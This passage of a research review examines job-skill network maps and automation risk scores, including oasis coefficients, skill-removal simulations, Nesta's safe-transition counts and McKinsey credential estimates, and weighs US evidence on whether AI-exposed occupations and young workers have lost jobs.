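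The 2019 version by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues reports a correlation of 0.97 between simulated and observed moves. The correlation is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they used the observed moves to build the network that directs the simulated workers. In the published version, they say their main result holds under several settings but the exact figures change. They leave out wages and assume people can move anywhere in the country. A real dispatcher might turn down a distant or badly paid job and stay unemployed longer.

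Even without a simulation, a map maker can check whether a job's neighbours are riskier than the job itself. Dworkin (2019), in *Network-driven differences in mobility and optimal transitions among automatable jobs*, proposed an "oasis coefficient" for this:

O(i) = [sum over neighbours j of s(i, j) × a(j)] / [sum over neighbours j of s(i, j)] − a(i)

Here a(i) is the job's own automation score, and s(i, j) is its similarity to neighbour j. In the toy graph, the office manager's neighbours are the clerk (score 0.80, similarity 0.4) and the bookkeeper (0.65, similarity 0.33). Their weighted average is 0.73 and the manager's own score is 0.30, so the manager's coefficient is 0.73 − 0.30 = 0.43. The clerk's coefficient is about −0.33, because the clerk's neighbours have lower automation scores.

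A job with a high coefficient could take in workers from riskier jobs nearby. In the mobility model, people already in that job can end up worse off, because the newcomers compete with them. The coefficient can't show which effect is stronger, since it doesn't account for vacancies or the number of people looking for work.

Dworkin applied this and similar measures to 683 US jobs, using O\*NET skills and Frey and Osborne's probabilities. The jobs most likely to be automated had the poorest connections to safe jobs, even after Dworkin adjusted for differences between sectors. As with Frank's communities, some of this pattern was built in, because the skills and the probabilities both come from O\*NET.

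Dworkin tested the links against data on how often workers changed jobs from 2011 to 2016. Among 277 jobs, skill similarity had an average correlation of 0.43 with how often workers moved between them. This supports using shared skills as a rough guide to where workers go, but it doesn't test the risk scores.

### Exposed jobs in the middle of the network

If an occupation connects many others, its decline could affect people who never worked in it. The 2025 review by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues suggests this could happen with office work. They drew a network of US occupations based on shared work activities, giving more weight to activities that few occupations share. The groups most exposed to AI were management, office and administrative support, and business and finance, and all three were near the centre.

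The reviewers think people in central occupations may find it easier to change jobs because their skills are useful in many others. But they also think that if these occupations shrink a lot, workers in other occupations could lose a way to move into new jobs through them, and the labour market could become more divided.

The six-job network from the section on domains shows how a route could disappear. The only link between its office triangle and its building triangle joins the office manager to the site manager. If employers stop hiring office managers, a bookkeeper loses the only route to site management, even if AI has no effect on site managers' work. A list of scores would mark the office manager as at risk but wouldn't show that the bookkeeper could lose this route.

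The review presents these effects as possibilities and doesn't test them. A job can also be near the middle of a drawing without connecting other jobs. Betweenness centrality, which is based on shortest paths, would be a better measure of connection. An even better one would use observed careers to count how many people pass through office jobs on the way to other work.

The reviewers also note that an occupation closely linked to highly affected occupations may be more exposed than its own score indicates. The same concern applies to the childcare workers in the simulation.

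### What if automation removes skills instead of jobs?

The mobility model changes the number of jobs but keeps the routes between them fixed. Lee, Jeong and Lee (2024), in *Automation Will Set Occupational Mobility Free*, instead kept the jobs and simulated changes to the routes. They reasoned that automation replaces skills, so a job may become easier to enter once a machine does the part that outsiders can't do.

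Lee and colleagues used 505 US occupations and 120 O\*NET skills, abilities and areas of knowledge, and counted a skill as needed if its importance was at least 2.5. They linked job A to job B if A needs at least 94% of B's skills. Unlike the skill transfer rate, this percentage measures how much of the new job a worker can already do. They chose 94% because the resulting links best matched the pattern of real US job changes between 2018 and 2023.

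They then removed skills one by one, starting with those most strongly associated with high Frey and Osborne probabilities. After each step, they looked for groups of occupations in which a worker could move from any job to any other, directly or through other jobs. The largest group started with 20 occupations, mainly managers. It changed little during the first 61% of the simulation, then grew in sudden jumps as separate groups merged.

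Removing a single skill could merge two groups of jobs. Dropping "production and processing" from the requirements for management analysts created a link from market research analysts to that job. Links already ran the other way, so people could now move in both directions, and the two groups became one.

Lee and colleagues conclude that automation will make it easier to change occupation, but this result depends on which skills their simulation removes. It removes only the 42 that correlate positively with Frey and Osborne's probabilities. Most of these are physical, sensory or technical, such as manual dexterity, strength and repairing. Because the simulation keeps clerical knowledge, programming and writing, which all correlate negatively, it mainly represents the effects of better robots rather than language models.

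Removing writing could have the opposite effect. Suppose a worker has 47 of the 50 skills that a new job needs, which is exactly 94%. If automation removes one of the three missing skills, the share rises to 47/49, or 96%, and the link remains. If it removes one of the 47 skills the worker has, the share falls to 46/49, or 93.9%, and the link disappears. The worker still lacks the same three skills, but they now make up a larger share of the skills the job needs. Most occupations need reading and writing, so under this rule, AI that took over those skills could break links between jobs.

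The simulation also has no vacancies or unemployed workers. Making a job easier to enter helps people who want to move into it but creates more competition for those already there. Automation could open more routes between jobs and still leave more people unemployed, depending on the number of vacancies.

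## Can workers in high-risk jobs move to safer ones that use the same skills?

Most high-risk occupations have safer ones close to them on job–skill graphs, but many workers would need retraining, a new qualification or a willing employer to make the move. People tend to move to jobs that use similar skills, though this tendency is weaker than the graphs suggest, and skills are only one of the things that determine whether a move is possible.

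### Do people move to jobs with similar skills?

In the studies by Frank and Dworkin, US workers moved more often between jobs with similar skills, but skill overlap left most of the variation unexplained. Dawson and colleagues ran a more direct test in Australia. They started with 8 million job adverts from 2012 to 2020 and measured how often each pair of skills mattered in the same adverts. They then defined the similarity of two jobs, A and B, as a weighted average over every pairing of a skill from one with a skill from the other:

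Θ(A, B) = [sum over a, b of w(a, A) × w(b, B) × θ(a, b)] / [sum over a, b of w(a, A) × w(b, B)]

Here w(a, A) is the importance of skill a in job A, and θ(a, b) is the complementarity of skills a and b, calculated as in the section on domains but from adverts instead of occupations.

This measure can be high even if two jobs share no skills. Suppose a metalworking job needs only metal cutting and a design job needs only computer-aided design. If 40 adverts rely on metal cutting, 50 on computer-aided design and 30 on both, the complementarity is 30/50, so the jobs have a similarity of 0.6, even though their Jaccard similarity is zero. Dawson and colleagues acknowledge that complementary skills can't necessarily replace each other, but still interpret a high score as a sign that a worker in one job could more easily do the other.

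To test the measure, they used the survey data on job changes described in the first section and paired each real move with a random one from the same starting occupation. The real moves were shorter on average, by 0.42 standard deviations. But a third of them were between jobs in the same occupation, and without those the difference fell to 0.14. If the distances follow a bell curve, a real change of occupation is shorter than a random one only about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

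The same third of moves inflates the model's 76% accuracy. A rule that counted a move as real only if it stayed within one occupation would catch a third of the real moves and reject nearly all the random ones, for an accuracy of about 67%. The skill distances alone reached 73%. Real moves also made up half of the test cases, whereas a worker choosing a new career will enter only one of hundreds of occupations. If the model misjudged 24% of 300 possible destinations, it would recommend about 70 unlikely ones.

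*The Iceberg Index* (2025) reports a higher figure from a similar check, with 85% of common career moves falling between occupations that its skill measure rates as highly similar. This figure is recall, the share of real moves that the measure catches. It doesn't measure how many pairs of similar occupations hardly anyone moves between, and those pairs would mislead workers who took them for realistic moves.

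### From sheet metal to industrial design

Dawson and colleagues give the example of a sheet-metal worker, whose job has an 82% probability of automation on Frey and Osborne's scores. The skills in adverts for this job closely resemble those in adverts for an industrial designer, whose job has a 4% probability of automation. They call the designer's job a "transition opportunity" that uses the worker's existing skills.

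Sheet-metal workers and designers of metal products both need to know how metal bends and which joints fail. But industrial designers usually need a degree and a portfolio, while sheet-metal workers usually learn through an apprenticeship. The move could therefore take years of study with little or no income, and an experienced tradesperson might earn less as a newly qualified designer. The example comes from the skill map alone, before the researchers add education, experience and pay to their model, and they give none of these for either job. The similarity score may be a good reason to look into the move, but it can't show whether the worker could afford it.

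### How many safe options do high-risk jobs have?

Kanders and colleagues, who made the Nesta map, tried to deal with some of these problems by setting three conditions for a good move:

- **Viable:** the two occupations have a similarity of at least 0.30 and are no more than one level apart on O\*NET's five-level scale of education, experience and training.
- **Desirable:** the move is viable, and typical pay in the new occupation is at least 75% of pay in the old one.
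- **Safe:** the new occupation isn't in the high-risk group.

The researchers assumed that people can usually move between ESCO occupations in the same four-digit ISCO group. The average similarity within these groups ranged from 0.15 for armed forces occupations to 0.97 for driving instructors. They set the cut-off at 0.30, one standard deviation below the mean of the group averages. This is quite strict in that only about 4% of all pairs of occupations pass. But the cut-off is based on how officials classified jobs rather than on where workers moved, and the researchers had not yet tested their routes in practice when they published the study.

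The other conditions are looser than they sound. One level on the O\*NET scale can separate a vocational qualification from a university degree, so a "viable" move could still take years. The pay rule counts a move that cuts someone's pay from £28,000 to £21,000 as desirable. Kanders and colleagues set the threshold at 75% of current pay because workers at the 25th percentile of an occupation's pay typically earn about that share of the median.

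The table shows the median number of moves that meet these conditions.

| | High-risk occupations | Other occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Desirable moves | 27 | 30 |
| Safe and desirable moves | 15 | 26 |

If we ignore the risk of the new job, workers in high-risk occupations have almost as many options as other workers. They have fewer safe options because jobs that use similar skills tend to have similar risk scores. Cashiers, for example, have 16 desirable moves, but 15 of them lead to other high-risk jobs.

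Nesta found that only 3% of high-risk occupations, including payroll clerks and library assistants, have no safe and desirable move. That is much more encouraging than the Egyptian map, where about three-quarters of high-risk adverts had no realistic route, but the two studies use different rules, and Nesta counts occupations while the Egyptian study counts adverts. Neither counts workers, so Nesta's figure counts cashiers and bingo callers equally, although there are far more cashiers.

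The number of options can also overstate how much choice a worker has. A list of 27 destinations may contain only a few kinds of work, because ESCO divides some work very finely. For example, an early years teacher's closest matches include Montessori school teacher and Freinet school teacher.

Kanders and colleagues illustrate the trade-offs with hotel concierges, who earn about £19,000 and have one of the highest risk scores on the map.

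| Possible new job | Similarity | Typical pay | Safe moves from there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel porter | 0.60 | £21,000 | 2 |
| Customer experience manager | 0.35 | £38,800 | 6 |
| Social security officer | 0.33 | £28,700 | 11 |

The job that is easiest to move into has the lowest pay and the fewest routes to other jobs. A concierge who would rather work in a social security office would have to learn benefits law.

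The researchers also tested whether learning one more skill would open new routes, which the Egyptian study didn't do. They added each of 100 widely used skills to every high-risk occupation and counted the new safe and desirable moves. Managing staff helped most, opening about three moves per occupation on average and 11 for concierges. About a third of the skills opened none for concierges. The test treats learning to manage staff as adding one entry to a list of skills, but a real concierge would need to be given a team to manage.

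### Credentials

*Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 11 million US workers may have to leave shrinking occupations for different ones by 2035. The estimate ranges from 6 million to 16 million, depending on how fast employers adopt automation and how that affects demand for workers. Of the 11 million, the study estimates that only about one in seven, or 1.6 million people, could move to a growing job with little or no retraining. The study is by the research institute of the consultancy McKinsey, and its figures come from the firm's model, not from observations of workers.

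The model rates each route on demand for the new occupation, skill overlap, pay and the time needed to get any legally required credentials. A "direct" route involves limited retraining and no loss of income, while a "winding" one involves learning more skills or taking a pay cut. Almost half of the workers may face an "unpaved" route, with large skill gaps, lower pay or extra credentials. Unlike the Egyptian transfer rate, McKinsey's skill overlap is the share of the new job's skills that the worker already has.

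About 85% of growing jobs require a credential, such as a degree, certificate or licence. Catlin (2026), in *McKinsey research shows AI creating more jobs than automation displaces*, a commentary written with Eric Kutcher, divides this into 38% required by law and 47% preferred by employers. If these are shares of growing jobs, as the total suggests, more than half of the credential requirements are employers' choices, which they could drop without a change in the law. The model's rating of a route is based only on the credentials required by law, so even a "direct" route may lead to an employer who wants a degree.

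Two of Catlin's examples show that skill overlap is a poor guide to how long a move takes. An administrative assistant already does about 58% of a project manager's work, including planning, scheduling and keeping records, but many adverts for project managers ask for a bachelor's degree and a professional certificate. A dishwasher has only about 20% of a home health aide's skills but can qualify with a month of instruction, though many employers prefer a longer course. The assistant's move could therefore take years longer, despite the much greater overlap.

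Even a short course can be too expensive if the worker has to give up wages to take it. But retraining can raise earnings for those who manage it. In *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?*, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues studied 1.9 million periods of publicly funded training in the United States between 2012 and 2024. They compared trainees with similar workers who had received only job-search help. For people leaving highly exposed occupations, the earnings gain from training rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 by 2022–2024. The researchers attribute most of the gain to moves into less exposed occupations. But workers weren't assigned to training at random, so some of the gain may be because trainees were more motivated or had more savings to live on.

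### Savings, age and location

Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, tried to measure which workers could cope best with losing a job. Their index of "adaptive capacity" covers 356 occupations, which employ 95.9% of the US workforce. It has four parts:

- **savings:** the occupation's median wealth, leaving out homes, businesses and vehicles and subtracting unsecured debt
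- **transferable skills:** how similar the occupation's skills and work activities are to those of other occupations
- **local jobs:** how densely jobs are packed into the areas where its workers live
- **age:** the share of its workers aged 55 or over, which lowers the score.

The skills part is an average over all possible destinations:

T(i) = [sum over j of n(j) × s(i, j) × (1 + g(j))] / [sum over j of n(j) × (1 + g(j))]

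Here n(j) is the number of workers in occupation j, s(i, j) is its similarity to occupation i, and g(j) is its projected growth rate. Large and growing occupations therefore count most. Because the score is an average, it can hide a close match. With two destinations of equal size and growth, an occupation with similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 would get the same score as one with 0.5 and 0.5.

Manning and Aguirre convert each part into standard deviations from the average and give all four equal weight. Suppose an occupation is 0.4 above average on transferable skills, 0.5 below on savings, 0.3 below on local jobs and 0.8 above on its share of older workers, which counts against it. Its combined score is (0.4 − 0.5 − 0.3 − 0.8)/4, or −0.3, so its workers are in a worse position than average despite having more transferable skills. The final index is a percentile, so a score of 0.75 means the occupation's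 average worker has a higher capacity than 75% of US workers.

Eloundou and colleagues' exposure scores put 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter. Of these, 26.5 million are in occupations that score above the median on the adaptive capacity index, 6.1 million are in occupations in the index's bottom quarter, and the remaining 4.5 million are in between.

The 26.5 million are 71% of the highly exposed group, compared with the 50% you would expect if exposure and capacity were unrelated. This seems to have more to do with money and location than with skills, since exposure has a correlation of 0.59 with savings and 0.43 with local job density, but only 0.23 with transferable skills. The index is relative, so half of all workers would be above the median even if everyone's savings halved.

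About 5 million of the 6.1 million poorly placed workers are in three groups: general office clerks, medical secretaries, and other secretaries outside legal and executive work. The total is sensitive to the cut-off. Office clerks are at the 22nd percentile, and if they were at the 26th, about 2.5 million workers would drop out of the count. The finding that clerical workers are the most vulnerable group is more secure, because it held when Manning and Aguirre built the index in other ways.

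The research Manning and Aguirre review gives some idea of how much each part matters. Nawakitphaitoon and Ormiston (2016) found that a 10-percentage-point increase in skill transferability was associated with 1–4% smaller earnings losses after displacement, a fairly modest benefit. Farber (2017) found that displaced US workers aged 55 to 64 were 16 percentage points less likely to be re-employed than those aged 35 to 44. Savings let people search for longer, but Card and colleagues (2007) found that severance pay worth two months' earnings didn't noticeably raise workers' next wage. Weighting the parts equally is therefore a simplification, as Manning and Aguirre acknowledge.

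The index also gives everyone in an occupation the same score. A web designer with no savings gets the same top score as a wealthy one, and a young secretary in a large city gets the same low score as one near retirement in a small town.

### Vacancies and employers

Skill overlap can't help workers move if employers in the related occupations aren't hiring. Dawson and colleagues used their full model to find new jobs for Australian domestic cleaners in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. Job adverts for the six most likely destinations had fallen sharply from a year earlier. Adverts for the seventh, caring for elderly and disabled people, were growing, so they recommended that one. Recommendations based on skills alone would have put the six shrinking occupations first, and cleaners would have had to compete with workers already losing jobs in them.

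Workers also need vacancies near where they live. *AI will create more jobs than it kills, McKinsey says* (Gioino, 2026) reports that about 76% of the growing jobs in McKinsey's model can't be done remotely. Many are in hospitals or on construction sites. A clerk whose town loses its insurance office may have to move house as well as change occupation.

Finally, an employer has to recognise the worker's skills. Kanders and colleagues found that a third of the moves that reduce risk are to a different sector, where workers often have no contacts and employers may not see how a newcomer's experience applies. Catlin describes companies that lay off administrative staff in one division while advertising for project coordinators in another.

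### The new job's score can rise too

A risk score describes a job at one moment, but the risk can change while a worker retrains. In 2013, someone moving from data entry to computer programming would have gone from an occupation with a 0.99 probability of computerisation to one with a probability of 0.48. But programmers now top Anthropic's ranking of occupations by observed AI use, above data-entry keyers.

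AI progress during retraining is especially likely to undermine moves that reuse many skills. Suppose the new job needs ten skills, six of which the worker already has, and its score is the percentage of those ten that AI can supply. When training starts, AI can supply two of the six familiar skills and none of the other four, so the score is 20 and the job is green by the Egyptian map's cut-offs. If AI can supply all six by the time training ends, the score is 60 and the job is red. The same progress would have made the old job riskier too, so the more skills two jobs share, the easier the move is but the less it protects the worker from AI that learns those skills.

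Moving to very different work avoids that problem, but the new job's safety then depends on other technologies. Kanders and colleagues warn that a major advance in robotics would sharply raise the risk of many construction and manufacturing jobs that now look safe. The sheet-metal worker faces the opposite problem, because the designer's job is safer by Frey and Osborne's scores, but desk work is more exposed than manual work in most recent scores. On Nesta's map, drafters, who prepare technical drawings, share the highest risk score with hotel concierges.

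A job can also change without becoming riskier. Ramírez and colleagues estimate that more than 70% of US workers might have to spend over 15% of their time on new tasks, so some of what a trainee learns may be out of date by the end of the course.

Map makers could at least show how fast each destination job's risk score is changing. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) scores occupations at successive stages of AI capability. With scores like these, a worker could tell a job that has stayed low-risk as AI improved from one that is close to moving into a higher risk category.

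## Have the occupations marked as high risk lost jobs?

Some high-risk occupations have lost jobs, but the group as a whole hasn't. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment in the most exposed fifth of US occupations grew by about 4% between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, compared with 6% for all occupations in its payroll data. But the number of workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations has fallen, and researchers disagree about how much of that fall is due to AI.

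Researchers have tested risk scores against employment, unemployment, hiring and pay, and the results can depend on which measure they use. If three clerks retire and their employer doesn't replace them, employment falls but nobody becomes unemployed. *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk* (Frank, Ahn and Moro, 2025) found only a weak link between an occupation's share of employment and its workers' risk of unemployment (a correlation of −0.13). Among computer and mathematical workers in Nebraska, both the share and the risk rose during the 2010s.

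### Employment from 2019 to 2024

Frey and Osborne's probabilities, first circulated in 2013, have had the longest time to prove right or wrong. Broady and colleagues compared them with official US employment figures for 70 occupations.

| Frey and Osborne's risk | Occupations | Average change in employment, 2019–24 | Occupations that lost jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (0.7 or more) | 36 | −3% | 21 (58%) |
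| Moderate | 18 | −6% | 11 (61%) |
| Low (below 0.3) | 16 | +8% | 8 (50%) |

Low-risk occupations had the best average change in employment, as the probabilities imply, but moderate-risk occupations did worse than high-risk ones. That reversal comes from models, the people who display clothes and other products, whose employment rose by 131%. The averages count every occupation equally, however few people work in it. Without models, the high-risk average would be about −6%, the same as the moderate-risk one. Similarly, removing prosthodontists, a small dental specialty that grew by 55%, would lower the low-risk average from 8% to about 5%.

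Counting the occupations that lost jobs avoids this problem and makes the three groups look much more alike. Some of the occupations with Frey and Osborne's highest probabilities did lose jobs. Employment fell by 51% for telemarketers and 47% for switchboard operators. But employment of industrial truck and tractor operators, with a probability of 0.93, grew by 28%.

The 70 occupations come from Tomlinson and colleagues' lists of the 40 occupations with the highest scores for use of Microsoft's Copilot and the 40 with the lowest. Occupations with scores in between are missing, so the 70 don't represent the labour market as a whole.

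Broady and colleagues also compared the total number of workers in each list. Between 2019 and 2024, employment grew by 4.05% in the occupations with high Copilot scores and fell by 1.3% in those with low scores. The pandemic probably explains much of this difference. In 2020, employment fell by 9.5% in the low-scoring occupations, many of which involve physical work, and by 4.2% in the high-scoring ones.

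Starting the comparison in 2022 reverses the result. Between 2022 and 2024, employment grew by 5.7% in the low-scoring occupations and by a little under 2% in the high-scoring ones. Neither comparison isolates the effect of AI, because the first includes the pandemic slump and the second includes part of the recovery. Broady and colleagues don't claim that AI caused any of these changes.

### Do the scores predict unemployment?

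Frank and colleagues used monthly records from every US state's unemployment insurance office from 2010 to 2020. For each broad occupational group, state and month, they calculated the risk of unemployment:

unemployment risk = people receiving benefits / (people receiving benefits + people employed)

If 500 former office workers in a state receive benefits and 9,500 people have office jobs there, the risk is 5%.

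They judged each score by its R², the share of the variation in unemployment risk that it accounts for:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average)

Suppose three groups have unemployment risks of 2%, 4% and 6%, and the predictions based on a score are 3%, 4% and 5%. The squared errors add up to 2 and the squared differences from the average add up to 8, so R² is 1 − 2/8, or 0.75.

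Single scores accounted for little of the variation. Frey and Osborne's probabilities accounted for 0.1%, and the best single score, from Arntz and colleagues, accounted for 10.7%. An ensemble of 12 scores, each with its own weight, accounted for 29.8%. A model with education, skills, location and time of year but no AI scores accounted for more, 57.4%, and adding the 12 scores raised this to 75.5%.

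Frank and colleagues conclude that each score captures a different part of AI's effect, and that relying on only one is misleading. But the ensemble of scores doesn't support marking high-scoring jobs as high risk. It gives negative weights to the score for language models and to an early score by Felten and colleagues, so occupations more exposed on these measures have a lower predicted risk of unemployment. Frey and Osborne's probability also has a negative weight once the model includes education and the other controls.

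Accounting for past unemployment is also much easier than forecasting it. If builders lose their jobs more often than nurses in most years, any number that separates builders from nurses, even the share of the day they spend outdoors, will account for some of the variation in unemployment. The unemployment records distinguish only about two dozen occupational groups, so a model that weights 12 scores can fit much of the usual difference between groups without measuring any effect of AI.

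The language-model score, for example, dates from 2023, but the researchers used it to account for unemployment from 2010 onwards, including years when nobody could have lost a job to a language model. They acknowledge that they applied scores retroactively and that they can't establish cause and effect.

The held-back data used to test the ensemble came from the same decade as the data used to build it. A real forecast made in 2015 would use only the scores and records available by then. To be useful, it would have to predict each group's unemployment over the next five years better than simply assuming that it will stay at its usual level.

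### The 18 occupations that BLS singled out

In November 2024, BLS named 18 occupations as examples of work it expected AI to affect. Employment in these occupations fell by 0.2% between May 2024 and May 2025, while total US employment rose by 0.8%, according to the Daily Herald's *US is starting to see heavy job losses*. One of the 18, medical secretaries and assistants, was growing fast because of the boom in health care. In the other 17, employment fell by 1.6% for the second year in a row.

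The 18 occupations have about 10 million workers, so a 1.6% fall in the other 17 is roughly 150,000 jobs. Customer service representatives alone lost 130,180 jobs, or 4.8% of their total. The group's result therefore depends heavily on this one occupation, although employment also fell among some sales representatives and among secretaries outside medicine, law and executive offices.

Leaving out medical secretaries makes sense, because growth in health care could hide an effect of AI, but it is one-sided unless occupations that may have shrunk for other reasons are left out too. Employment of broadcast announcers and radio disc jockeys fell by 20.8% between May 2022 and May 2025, for example, but radio was losing listeners to streaming services long before ChatGPT. Call centres may have moved work abroad or cut back after hiring too many people during the pandemic. A comparison with total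 employment can't separate these causes from AI.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

Brynjolfsson and colleagues have the most detailed evidence of a decline. They use records from the payroll company ADP, which cover between 3.5 and 5 million full-time US workers a month. They include only firms that were in the data continuously from January 2021 to June 2026. They divide occupations into fifths using the middle version of Eloundou and colleagues' scores, as rated by GPT-4.

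Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the rest (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). Older workers show no comparable gap.

Nearly half of the 19% gap comes from growth in less exposed occupations, and the decline in exposed ones comes from weaker hiring, so the 19% is not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. The likelihood of leaving a job, by choice or not, fell at least as much for young workers in the most exposed occupations as for those in the least exposed.

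The gap has widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19%. Earlier versions of the study highlighted declines of 13% and then 16%, but the researchers had adjusted those figures for shocks to individual firms, so they aren't comparable with the 19%. The adjusted estimates have since proved more sensitive to how the researchers process the data.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared how people use AI in each occupation, based on Anthropic's records of whether Claude does a task (automated use) or helps a person with it (collaborative use). Employment growth among workers aged 22 to 25 was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations that were one standard deviation higher on automated use. Collaborative use had no significant link with their employment, and was associated with slightly faster growth among workers aged 41 to 49. This pattern is some of the best evidence that AI is involved,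 because a general slump in office hiring wouldn't obviously produce it.

Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger also found, using US CVs and job adverts, that fewer people were entering junior jobs. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) compares this result with the payroll findings. Tucker (2026), at the US Census Bureau, found a similar pattern by age and industry in government records.

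Layoffs may matter too. In California, Hyman and colleagues (2026) found signs of higher layoff rates among exposed workers with college degrees. They linked unemployment insurance claims to two measures of exposure, one for what AI could do and one for how people use it (California Policy Lab, *Technical Appendix Tracking AI Related Job Loss*, 2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe this evidence as suggestive.

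### Could something else explain the gap?

US interest rates started to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, so higher borrowing costs could have led firms to stop hiring. To test this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the fifth least exposed. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed group fell by 17.9 percentage points relative to the least exposed. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates changed the gap only slightly, to 17.8 points.

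This is partly because some of the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as those in construction, have little exposure to AI. The researchers had already argued in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that interest rates were a poor explanation for the fall in entry-level hiring. But their measure of sensitivity uses data from before 2020 and mostly captures effects on industries that produce goods, so it may miss some of the effect on office jobs.

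Technology firms hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back, but this seems to explain little of the gap. Leaving out computer occupations made almost no difference to it, and leaving out technology firms reduced it only slightly.

Remote work is a more contested explanation. New workers may be harder to train remotely, and many exposed jobs can be done from home. Lambert and Schindler (2026) found that adjusting for remote work greatly weakened the link between AI exposure and junior hiring. Using their measure of remote work, Brynjolfsson and colleagues still found a gap of 15.2 points. Lambert and Schindler used different data, drawn from online professional profiles and job adverts, and defined junior workers by role rather than by age, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues did.

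Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation makes the biggest difference, cutting the gap from 17.9 to 9.1 points. Also adjusting for interest rates and remote work cuts it to 8.0, which is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Graduates may be struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disruption to their education during the pandemic, which would make the smaller figure the better estimate. But AI may also be replacing the kind of knowledge that people learn at college, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect.

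Education does not seem to be the whole explanation, because even among occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, the most exposed ones lost young workers while the least exposed ones grew.

The timing makes it hard to attribute the decline in exposed jobs to ChatGPT alone. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank et al., 2026) concludes that the deterioration began before ChatGPT's release, and payroll data also show earlier changes. Early in the pandemic, young workers' employment in exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed ones. It has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic gain, returning relative employment to roughly its 2018–19 level by November 2022. A post-pandemic correction should have stopped there, but relative employment fell another 17 points. A longer-running trend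 unrelated to AI could still account for some of the decline.

Finally, ADP's clients may not be typical employers. The payroll sample overrepresents large firms and people in exposed occupations. The American Community Survey, a large government survey, shows a much smaller gap for the same age group between 2022 and 2024.

| Gap between the most and least exposed fifths, ages 22–25 | ADP payroll data | American Community Survey |
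|---|---|---|
| All industries | −13.2 points | −2.2 points |
| Professional, information and financial services | −23.1 points | −21.3 points |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 points | +24.5 points |

The two sources agree about the office-based industries in the second row, where an effect of language models seems most likely, but disagree about schools, hospitals and government. Some young people may have moved to employers outside the ADP sample instead of leaving exposed work. A change in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may also explain part of the difference. The 19% applies to the firms in the sample and shouldn't be treated as a national figure until researchers resolve the disagreement.

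### Unemployment in exposed occupations

Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic compared unemployment among the quarter of workers most exposed to AI, by their own measure of observed use, with unemployment among the 30% whose occupations score zero. They used the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey behind the official US unemployment rate. Since ChatGPT's release, unemployment in the most exposed group has risen slightly relative to the zero-score group, but the difference isn't statistically significant.

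Their method would detect a relative rise of about one percentage point, which is around 400,000 people for a quarter of the US workforce. The result therefore rules out a collapse in office work, but the method could still have missed a good deal of hardship. The two groups also differ in many ways besides exposure. Before ChatGPT's release, the exposed workers earned 47% more on average and were far more likely to have a graduate degree.

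Massenkoff and McCrory found that workers aged 22 to 25 started jobs in highly exposed occupations at a rate 14% lower than in 2022. The fall was only just statistically significant, and there was no such fall among older workers. (Anthropic's original chart swapped the two groups' labels, and the company corrected it in March 2026, according to TechInformed.) The young people who weren't hired may have stayed in their old jobs, found other work or gone back to college. Surveys also record job changes less reliably than payroll data do.

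They report that occupations with higher observed use also have weaker official growth projections. Each additional 10 percentage points of exposure goes with 0.6 points less projected growth by 2034. This compares one prediction with another, so it can't show whether either is right.

Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025), in *AI and Jobs: The Final Word (Until the Next One)*, used five measures of exposure to check whether the choice mattered. Between 2022 and early 2025, unemployment rose by 0.30 percentage points among the fifth of workers most exposed according to Felten and colleagues' 2021 score, and by 0.94 points among the least exposed fifth. Exposed workers also weren't leaving the labour force or switching occupations more often.

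Only two of the five measures, both based on language models' ratings of tasks, showed a relative rise in unemployment among exposed workers, of about 0.2 and 0.3 percentage points. Language models may be better at identifying the work that AI affects, but the differences are so small that the occupations rated as exposed may have been doing slightly worse for other reasons.

Eckhardt and Goldschlag also found that unemployment had risen among young workers and recent graduates whether or not their occupations were exposed. This contradicts the payroll data less than it seems to, because the survey usually assigns unemployed people to their last occupation. A graduate who has never had a job may therefore not count as an unemployed programmer or accountant. If employers stop hiring beginners, some of the people affected won't appear in any exposed occupation's unemployment rate.

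### What the autumn 2026 studies add

Job growth in exposed occupations looks stronger over a longer period. *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations*, a Pew Research Center analysis (Smith, October 2026), compared US employment in 2017–19 with January 2023 to June 2026. Employment fell by about 2.6% in occupations with an exposure score of 0 but grew by 9.3% in those with a score of 3.5.

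Men account for nearly all of that growth. At a score of 3.5, men's employment grew by 17.8% and women's by 0.5%, a gap that comes largely from workers without a bachelor's degree. Part of the reason may be that men and women do different kinds of jobs. In the payroll data, men in the most exposed fifth are more likely than women to have technical jobs such as software development. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found steeper declines for young women than for young men.

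Pew's comparison starts at least three years before ChatGPT's release, so much of the growth in exposed occupations could have come before AI affected them. Smith leaves out 2020–22, which removes the worst of the pandemic but doesn't show how much employment changed before and after the end of 2022.

In Europe, researchers have less to work with. Bertamini, Arsenio and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?*, examined a widely quoted index of AI hiring in 24 to 27 countries. It measures growth in the hiring of people with AI skills relative to growth in all hiring:

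R = Δlog(AI-skilled hires) − Δlog(all hires)

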